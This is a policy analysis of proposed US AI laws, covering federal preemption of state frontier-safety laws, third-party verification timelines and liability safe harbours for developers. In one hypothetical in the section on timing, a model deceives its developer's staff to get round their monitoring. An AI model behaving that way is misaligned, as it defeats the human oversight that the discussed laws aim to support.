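Representatives Obernolte and Trahan have twice proposed preempting state requirements. They published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in early June 2026, then introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act seven weeks later. The House referred the later bill to its energy and science committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

The June draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model" for three years. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes exemptions for laws of general application, common-law remedies, and laws about how people use or deploy AI. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the clause could still override all three state frontier laws.

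It could also have gone far beyond them. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) points out that no existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so nobody can be sure how judges would read it. Bullock expects them to consider what a state law does as well as how the state has labelled it. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because it effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. By the same reasoning, a state law about chatbots for children might be preempted if a company could comply only by changing how it trains its model.

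Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly have displaced a Texas law that forbids developing AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material, as well as laws in California and Colorado that have little to do with catastrophes. He worries more about laws that states haven't written yet, because the ban would have covered most of 2027 to 2029, when he expects more capable models to make stronger laws politically possible.

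The FRONTIER Act comes closer to simply replacing state requirements with federal ones. Its preemption clause covers transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting, and the bill imposes its own duties in each area. States could still protect minors, regulate businesses that use AI, and set rules for their own purchases.

| | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
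|---|---|---|
| State laws it blocks | Those specifically regulating the development of any AI model | Those imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas of catastrophic risk |
| Duration | Three years | No end date |
| Laws to protect children | Uncertain if they affect training | Expressly spared |
| When the ban starts | No delay in the official summary | No delay |

Under the newer clause, states may not "adopt or enforce" laws that impose "new" obligations on developers, but "new" is ambiguous. S.B. 53 and its New York and Illinois counterparts would survive if it means later than the federal act, but could be preempted if it means additional to the federal duties. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, names all three laws as the clause's targets, which supports the second reading. But courts needn't follow the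 sponsors' summary, so Congress should define the word.

The ban would also cover more companies than the federal duties do. In the bill text from the U.S. House, preemption protects anyone who builds or owns an AI model, but the audit and IVO requirements apply only to companies that spend more. A startup that built a dangerous model cheaply would face neither requirement, and no state could make it hire an outside tester.

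This gap could grow. The bill lets the Under Secretary raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but only Congress can lower them. As training becomes cheaper, more dangerous models may fall below the thresholds, while the ban on state action stays in place permanently.

States would keep some influence. Their attorneys general could ask to receive developers' incident and verification reports, challenge redactions that seem too broad, and sue for up to $1 million a day when developers break the federal rules. A state could therefore act if the federal government ignored a violation, but it could not pursue its own case if the federal Attorney General sued over the same violation. States also couldn't enforce the Commerce Secretary's emergency orders.

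States could also use their buying power. The bill leaves their procurement rules in place, so California could refuse to buy any model that an independent evaluator hadn't tested. A developer could still refuse testing if it was willing to lose the state's business, but California is a large customer. The state's new system for designating IVOs would probably also remain in effect, since no developer has to use it.

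On a literal reading, the FRONTIER Act doesn't meet Anthropic's standard. Its computing threshold is ten times higher than Anthropic's, its definition of catastrophic risk doesn't include automated AI research, and it could take far longer than six months to bring in outside evaluators. In other respects it is stronger than anything Anthropic firmly recommends, because it licenses the verifiers and lets the Secretary stop a model. Requiring Congress to match the framework measure by measure could block a law that was better overall. A more sensible test would compare what the state and federal systems would each do about the same dangerous model.

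### The case for one national rule

In an October commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londono (2026) argued that a federal AI framework should be a single statute that overrides state law. He thinks experience with other digital technologies has shown that a patchwork of state laws is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating".

Overlapping requirements have added a fairly small burden so far. The three state frontier laws have much the same content, and obeying one seldom means breaking another. California gives a developer 15 days to report most critical incidents, whereas the FRONTIER Act would give it 72 hours. A developer that met the shorter deadline would satisfy both, although it might have to fill in two forms.

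If California and New York each required a model to pass their own tests before release, a developer would have to satisfy both, and the slower state could delay the launch. Companies can block users in one state from a hosted model, but not from one whose weights anyone can download. The strictest state would in effect decide for people who can't vote there. Two states might also demand incompatible safeguards. These problems are a strong argument for reserving the power to block releases for the federal government, but a weak one for stopping states from requiring an audit or a published report.

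National security is a reason for a similar division. If fifty state offices held details of a model's most dangerous abilities, spies would have more targets, but a state that only requires proof of a competent test doesn't need those details.

OpenAI's point about China does little to support replacing state requirements with federal ones. A Chinese developer that ignores California law might ignore federal law too, so the point is mostly an argument against burdening American companies at all. But the federal government has tools, such as import and procurement bans, that could keep a foreign model out of much of the American market.

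The best argument for federal rules is that the federal government is better equipped to regulate. Bullock notes that California's law allows a company to comply with a bare and general safety framework, which is what he says xAI has published. Illinois requires audits but gives no agency express power to write detailed rules for them, so auditors may compete for clients by being the least demanding. The federal Commerce Department has decades of experience with complicated regulation. Bullock argues that Congress should start building federal regulatory capacity now, because the government can't create it during a crisis.

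These are reasons to pass a federal law, but most of them would still apply if state laws stayed in force alongside it. Supporters of a federal law usually have to accept preemption to get it passed. Obernolte had long wanted to override state AI laws, and in 2025 he supported a moratorium that would have replaced them with almost nothing. He had to accept real federal duties to get a Democratic partner, Trahan, who had to accept preemption. Bullock thinks replacing state catastrophic-risk laws with a robust federal version would be a very reasonable deal, but he judged that the June draft would do more harm than good as written.

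### The case against replacing state law

Federal preemption can stop states from requiring more than federal law does, even where federal law requires nothing. The 2025 moratorium was the clearest example. The FRONTIER Act sets minimum requirements for the largest companies but requires little of a small developer with a dangerous model. Congress could fix that by letting states regulate any developer that federal audits don't cover.

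Congress often sets a minimum standard and lets states go further, as it has done with the minimum wage. If it did the same for testing, developers would know the least they had to do everywhere, though they would object that they still didn't have a single rule. States that wanted more could recognise federal tests through a system like the one in S.B. 53.

States also legislate faster. They have passed three frontier safety laws, while Congress has passed none. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom cited the lack of a comprehensive federal framework when he signed the state's law. Much of what Congress is now considering began in the states. Bullock found that parts of the June draft copied SB 53 almost word for word.

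State laws also put pressure on Congress to act, because a developer that fears a dozen different testing laws has a strong reason to lobby for a federal one. Permanent preemption removes that reason, and the developer can then focus on keeping the federal rules as they are. An expiry date restores the pressure, because developers must persuade Congress to renew preemption. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group's complaint that the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft's three-year limit was still better than the later FRONTIER Act's open-ended ban. A law could combine that limit with the Act's narrower scope.

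An expiry date would force developers to prepare for two outcomes, because state laws that had been dormant for three years might suddenly apply again if Congress deadlocked and let the ban lapse. Companies would dislike that uncertainty, but it would also bring them back to negotiations.

### Why the order of events matters

A preemption clause can take effect the day the president signs the bill, but a testing system takes years to build. Suppose the next Congress passes the FRONTIER Act unchanged, it becomes law on 1 March 2027, and courts accept the sponsors' view of which state laws it displaces.

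| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | States can no longer enforce their rules on safety frameworks, audits or incident reports |
| 28 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commerce Department to write its main rules and open a channel for incident reports |
| 1 January 2028 | Illinois's yearly audits would have begun |
| 1 March 2028 | Large developers must have published a safety framework and hired an auditor |
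| One year after the first suitable IVO gets its licence | The largest developers must have hired an IVO |

Suppose that in April 2027 a developer discovers that one of its models has deceived staff to get round their monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. S.B. 53 would have given the developer 15 days to tell California. The new law requires a report within 72 hours, but through a federal channel that needn't exist until late August. For up to six months, nobody could enforce a duty to report the incident unless it put lives in imminent danger. The developer might have to report the incident once the channel opened, but the bill doesn't specify this.

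The wait for outside verification would be longer. If the Under Secretary licensed the first suitable IVO on 1 December 2027, the largest developers would have until 1 December 2028 to hire one. The first report could arrive as late as June 2029, 27 months after the states lost their powers. If no organisation with room for a client ever got a licence, the developers would never have to hire one, and the states would still be unable to require a substitute.

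Some federal protection would apply from the start. Developers would have to publish a report with each new model, and the Secretary could issue emergency orders. But the Secretary would have to recognise an emergency without reports from IVOs and, for the first six months, without a channel for incident reports.

If Congress overrode state requirements, the states would immediately lose only disclosure rules and the coming Illinois audits, because they don't require outside tests today. The greater loss would be the power to require more later. For example, if a serious incident in the summer of 2027 persuaded California to require independent tests before release, federal law would already forbid it.

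OpenAI's blueprint could produce an even longer gap, since compulsory CAISI evaluations have no start date. If CAISI took years to become ready and Congress treated the framework as "in place" from the day it passed, state requirements would be blocked for all of that time.

Legislators can avoid a gap in oversight by tying each part of the ban on state rules to the federal duty that replaces it. State incident-reporting rules would lapse when the federal reporting channel opened, and state audit rules would lapse when federal audits had begun. States would lose the right to require model testing only after a federal tester had shown that it could examine every covered model on time. An independent body such as the Government Accountability Office could confirm each step, so that an administration couldn't declare an unstaffed office ready. If Congress later cut the tester's budget until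 it could no longer do the work, the states would regain their powers.

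## Legal protection offered in return for testing

A developer can be sued in state court even if no state may regulate it. People injured by a product can seek damages under ordinary negligence and product liability law, which has no exemption for AI models. Some developers and legislators have therefore considered a trade in which a company that accepts outside checks gets a safe harbour, meaning protection from some of these suits.

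Giving developers legal protection in return for testing could weaken a testing mandate. If a tester can only give advice, the fear of paying damages may be a developer's main reason to act on a bad result, and legal protection would reduce that fear.

### Forms of safe harbour

Suppose terrorists use a model to make a pathogen. The victims' families sue the developer for leaving a known weakness in its bioweapon filter, and the developer replies that the model had passed an outside test. How much that defence helps depends on the kind of safe harbour the law provides. The table lists these kinds roughly from strongest to weakest.

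| Protection | Effect on the families' case |
|---|---|
| Immunity | The court dismisses it, however careless the developer was, unless an exception applies |
| Cap on damages | The families can win, but they share no more than a fixed sum |
| Affirmative defence | The developer wins if it proves that it met the law's requirements |
| Presumption of due care | The court assumes that the developer was careful until the families show otherwise |
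| Evidence | The jury hears about the test and decides how much it matters |

American law already uses most of these protections for other risks. Congress has capped what the nuclear industry must pay after an accident, and in Ohio, companies that follow a recognised cybersecurity programme have an affirmative defence to some data-breach claims.

This order is approximate, because a very low cap could protect a developer better than an affirmative defence. Immunity also ends a case early, often before the developer has to hand over internal documents. A presumption may add little, since plaintiffs who sue for negligence must already prove that the developer was careless. It matters more if the law also requires unusually strong proof to overcome it. The weakest form changes almost nothing, because courts generally already let a defendant show that it met an official standard, without treating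 that as proof of care.

### Requests in 2025

When the White House collected advice for its AI Action Plan in March 2025, OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership between the federal government and AI companies, with liability protections for companies that joined. It specifically named relief from state rules on the security of frontier models, so it may have meant protection from regulation more than from lawsuits by injured people. Google argued that developers often can't see or control what customers do with their models and shouldn't be held responsible for customers' misuse. Google's proposal would protect developers whether or not anyone had tested their models.

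An early version of California's S.B. 813 would have given developers a defence in lawsuits over injury and property damage if an approved private panel had certified their model. Certification was voluntary, so the defence was a large part of its appeal. But a developer with several panels to choose from could have obtained the defence by going to the most lenient one.

Supporters hoped other states would adopt the panels. Andrew Freedman, a co-founder of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, said this could create a policy "that can be national, even if it's not federal", according to an article excerpted on the California State Senate's *In The News* page. In the same article, the policy analyst Dean Ball said the "lowest-hanging fruit" for the industry was a federal standard that, as one side of an exchange, shielded developers from most liability. He thought OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and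 even Meta could agree on something. OpenAI and Anthropic have since disagreed publicly about immunity.

### The Illinois immunity bill

Senator Bill Cunningham introduced S.B. 3444 in Illinois in February 2026. In April, Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it.

The bill deals with "critical harms", which kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or do at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm must come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that acts without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime for a person. Under the text in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a developer would not be liable for such a harm if it met three conditions:

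1. It did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly.
2. It published a safety protocol and followed it before releasing the model.
3. It published a report on the model's risks at release.

The bill gives developers immunity for all but the worst conduct. A developer would not lose the protection through ordinary carelessness, only through conduct at least as bad as recklessness, which means knowing of a serious risk and going ahead anyway. The protection covers only the largest disasters, so a careless developer might have to compensate the victims of an attack that injured 99 people but not the victims of one that injured 100.

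The bill also does not require an outside test. The protocol must describe "whether and how" the developer uses third parties to assess its models, so a company could write that it uses none. A thorough test might even leave a developer in a worse legal position than a company that had avoided looking closely, because a report that the developer's filter was weak would help victims prove recklessness.

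A developer with a suitable protocol could instead qualify by agreeing to be bound by the EU's code of practice or by making an agreement with a federal agency. The agreement would have to give the agency access to the developer's models for evaluation and let it release information about its evaluations of models already on the market. As in OpenAI's 2025 letter to Governor Newsom, the agreement alone would be enough, whatever the tests found. Read literally, this route would excuse the developer even from following its own protocol. The letter concerned only California's regulations, but in Illinois the developer would gain immunity from victims' lawsuits.

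OpenAI told Wired that the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses. Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of state and local government relations, called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Anthropic supported another Illinois bill, S.B. 3261, which would require public plans for safety and child protection and make developers liable for certain harms to children.

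Two law professors who spoke to Munis sided with Anthropic. Anat Lior of Drexel University pointed out that people who carry out highly dangerous activities are typically liable whatever their state of mind, and that victims would find intent very hard to prove. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has worked with legislators on bills to increase developers' liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would get near-total protection for very little in return. The bill's text supports Weil's objection, since it doesn't require anyone to publish a protocol, and a developer that publishes none only loses the immunity.

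The Senate extended the bill's deadline three times, then sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May without a recorded vote, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) page. Illinois instead enacted S.B. 315, which requires annual audits. *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed that bill before the legislature passed it. State officials will enforce the law. It contains no private right of action, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, so victims can't sue a developer just for breaking it, but they can still sue for negligence.

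OpenAI wanted immunity when one bill offered it, but in the same state and the same spring it endorsed S.B. 315, which made audits compulsory without granting immunity.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic proposed in June

OpenAI's June blueprint, published less than seven weeks after the company was reported to support S.B. 3444, calls for liability rules that "preserve accountability for severe harms" and don't "provide blanket safe harbors from responsibility". The word "blanket" leaves room for narrower protections, such as a liability cap, an affirmative defence or a presumption, so the blueprint isn't necessarily a reversal. OpenAI could argue that S.B. 3444 wasn't a blanket safe harbour either, since its protection excluded intentional and reckless harm. "Accountability" is also vague, because a developer that pays a fine to the government is accountable in a sense, even if the victims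 get nothing.

The company could settle this by saying whether it would still support S.B. 3444 and whether it thinks passing a CAISI evaluation should make a developer harder to sue.

OpenAI asks for one narrow protection, "legal certainty" for developers that share threat intelligence, evaluation methods and lessons from incidents. It probably has in mind competition law, which can restrict coordination between competitors. This protection would help testers without taking anything away from victims.

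Anthropic's June framework states that compliance with a federal regime "should not itself confer immunity, a safe harbor, or a presumption against liability" under state law. That rejects every form of protection except the weakest, in which a developer could tell a jury that it had followed the federal rules and the jury could decide how much weight to give that. The sentence covers only claims under state law, so it leaves open what protection a developer should have if Congress created a new federal right to sue.

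In the autumn Anthropic also circulated a draft federal bill, which leaked in October. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make dangerous releases legally harder to prevent than they are now. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft translated the June framework into legislative language and didn't include everything Anthropic wanted. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that this is a poor defence, because a company that circulates a bill shows Congress what it would accept. Legislators who want to know a developer's conditions should give its draft bills at least as much weight as its published principles. Anthropic could remove any doubt about liability by putting its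 June sentence into every draft it circulates.

### How immunity can make a precaution unprofitable

An example shows why the strength of the protection matters. Suppose a disaster would cost a developer $10 billion in damages, and a precaution costing $100 million would reduce the chance of disaster from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

The precaution reduces the developer's expected damages from $200 million (2 per cent of $10 billion) to $50 million. That saves $150 million, so the precaution is worth taking.

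Now suppose that passing an outside test brings immunity. Models with the precaution always pass, but so do 60 per cent of models without it. A developer that takes the precaution pays no damages. One that skips it has a 40 per cent chance of failing the test and facing the usual $200 million, so its expected damages are $80 million. That is less than the precaution costs, so the developer skips it, and the chance of disaster is four times what it would have been without the safe harbour.

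The result depends on the share of models without the precaution that pass the test. If that share is *q*, the precaution saves (1 − *q*) × $200 million, which equals its $100 million cost when *q* is 50 per cent. So with immunity, the developer has a financial reason to take the precaution only if the test catches more than half of the models without it.

Weaker protection does less harm. For example, a developer that passes the tests might owe only half the usual damages, because a cap limits them to $5 billion or a presumption defeats half the claims.

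| Protection for a model that passes | Expected damages without the precaution | Expected damages with it | Saving | Does the developer take it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200 million | $50 million | $150 million | Yes |
| Half the damages | $140 million | $25 million | $115 million | Yes |
| Immunity | $80 million | $0 | $80 million | No |

With these numbers, the developer stops taking the precaution once the protection removes more than about 71 per cent of the damages it would owe. A cap on damages for tested models would therefore have to be at least about $2.9 billion to keep the developer taking the precaution.

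The example makes several assumptions:

- The developer decides on the precaution before the test and releases the model whatever the result.
- Among models without the precaution, those that pass are as dangerous as those that fail.
- The developer cares only about money and doesn't lose customers after a disaster.
- Victims always sue and win, and the developer can pay in full.

The first assumption favours the safe harbour. If a developer could add the precaution after failing and then retake the test, it would start without the precaution and have a 40 per cent chance of needing it later, so the expected cost would be $40 million instead of $100 million. Sixty per cent of such models would reach the public without the precaution, and the overall chance of disaster would be 1.4 per cent. This could happen even under a law that kept models off the market until they passed.

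The last assumption overstates the power of lawsuits. Families would have to prove that the terrorists couldn't have carried out the attack without the model, and the developer would blame the terrorists. If victims won only half the time, the precaution would save the developer just $75 million even without a safe harbour, so the developer would skip it. It would also skip the precaution if it had only $5 billion to pay damages. Immunity weakens the developer's incentive less in those cases, but they also show why a legislature shouldn't rely on lawsuits alone.

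The example also assumes the developer pays for a disaster even if it took the precaution. In a negligence case, a developer that had taken every reasonable precaution would normally owe nothing. The precaution would then save $200 million without a safe harbour. With immunity it would still save only $80 million, so the 50 per cent break-even point would not change.

Nobody knows how often dangerous frontier models pass external tests. They would probably pass more often if developers chose their own testers or knew the questions in advance, so a safe harbour would make both conditions more harmful.

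### The case for protecting developers

The best argument for legal protection is that it encourages candour. An honest tester needs to read internal messages, interview worried staff and write down what is wrong, and a victim's lawyer would want all of that as evidence. Without protection, company lawyers may tell staff to put less in writing, or choose a tester who writes vague reports. The law firm Cooley has already given a warning of this kind about the Illinois audits.

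A law can protect candid disclosures without excusing the harm. In aviation, nobody may use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause of a crash as evidence in a suit for damages, but families can still sue the airline and use the facts that investigators collected. An AI law could keep interviews and voluntary reports of near misses out of court while letting victims use the test results. It should not let a developer hide a serious warning that it chose to ignore, because such a warning is the best evidence of recklessness.

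Developers can also argue that nobody will insure them against an unlimited loss, but insurers already limit what each policy pays, so they don't need the law to limit what the developer owes. Insurance would help victims, since a policy can pay when the company can't, and an insurer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to check the developer's precautions. If Congress did want a cap, it could require the same in return as it does from nuclear plant operators, who must carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund for large accidents. Without a similar duty on AI developers, victims would bear the losses above the cap.

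Legal protection can also persuade companies to submit to testing. This argument is strong while testing is voluntary, because a developer that invites testers in may create evidence against itself while a more secretive competitor does not. It is much weaker when the law requires testing, because developers don't need a reward for doing what they must do anyway. The protection then mainly wins the industry's support for the bill, and legislators should consider whether a smaller concession would be enough.

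Another concern is that it would be unfair to a developer if a jury called its model's safeguards careless after officials had examined them and told the developer they were good enough. The strength of this objection depends on how much the officials examined, a question the Supreme Court has faced in cases about medical devices.

### How medical device law ties protection to scrutiny

Federal law bars states from imposing requirements on a medical device that differ from or add to the federal ones. In two cases, the Supreme Court had to decide whether this also stopped injured patients from suing the manufacturer.

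In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court let a patient sue the manufacturer of a pacemaker that had failed, largely because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had checked whether the device resembled an older one, not whether it was safe. The manufacturer had used the less demanding of two routes to market, which requires showing that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. That review took about 20 hours on average, compared with 1,200 for full premarket approval.

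*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a catheter that burst in a patient's artery during surgery. The FDA had given the device full approval after weighing its risks and benefits and finding reasonable assurance that it was safe and effective. The manufacturer couldn't make changes that affected its safety without the agency's permission. The Supreme Court held that the patient could not sue over the approved design. Patients may still sue if a manufacturer violates the federal requirements.

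One reason the Court gave for preferring the agency's judgment to a jury's is that a jury sees the person a device injured but not the patients it helped. The same reasoning applies to AI, because the people who benefit from a powerful model won't be in court after a disaster.

Legal protection for AI developers should grow with the depth of the official examination. A CAISI agreement, a compliance audit and an advisory evaluation all fall well short of the approval in *Riegel*, so none justifies immunity. Hassabis's plan for compulsory tests would come closer once models had to pass them before sale. Even then, a developer that changed its model should lose the protection until the new version had been tested.

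S.B. 3444, by contrast, would excuse a developer from the protocol and the report if the developer foresaw no material difference between a new model and one it had already evaluated. This resembles the lighter review in *Lohr*, except that the developer would make the comparison itself and would receive the immunity that the Court refused.

### Lawsuits under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act contains no safe harbour for developers, so a company could meet all the Act's requirements and still be sued. But the Act also bans new state obligations, including those on outside testing, and the ban covers any law "or other requirement". In *Riegel*, the Supreme Court treated the duties that judges and juries enforce in injury cases as state requirements. A developer might therefore argue that a family suing over an injury can't win by showing that a careful company would have hired another tester.

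The argument would probably fail, because the House bill exempts generally applicable laws that don't target AI developers, and negligence law is one of these. Still, Congress could remove the doubt by adding one sentence that preserves common-law claims, as the June draft of the Great American AI Act did.

The bill's one exception to IVOs' immunity, for wilful misconduct, is very narrow. Families would need clear and convincing evidence of such misconduct, which the bill defines using the law that protects makers of emergency vaccines. An IVO that had followed its obligations and the Under Secretary's rules could not be guilty of it. Families also couldn't demand documents from an IVO before it had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case. They could still sue the developer, which has the most control over the model and so would still have a reason to be careful.

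A favourable IVO report would probably help a developer in court, but judges should be careful with it. The IVO must decide whether a developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, whereas a negligence case usually depends on whether the developer should have taken one more precaution. In the example above, a model worth $50 billion to its users, with $200 million in expected harm, would easily satisfy an IVO even though a $100 million precaution would have prevented most of that harm. A law that treated the IVO's approval as proof of due care would excuse the developer for skipping that precaution.

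### Liability proposals in the autumn of 2026

By the autumn, some members of Congress wanted to make developers easier to sue. Around the end of September, senators from both parties sought civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models when someone misuses them, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. They argued that this would give companies more reason to prevent cyberattacks by rogue AI agents. Early in October, a House Democrat circulated a draft bill to help people harmed by AI systems sue developers for damages, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The same day, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate framework for catastrophic risks.

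Criminal liability could discourage voluntary testing. An executive who might go to prison over a known danger has a strong reason to fix it, but also a reason not to commission tests that could reveal others. Compulsory testing would reduce that problem because the executive couldn't avoid the results.

Congress could also make developers liable for catastrophes whether or not they had been careless, and then let those that passed a thorough independent test defend themselves by proving that they had taken reasonable care. This would reward developers for passing without taking away any of victims' existing rights to sue.
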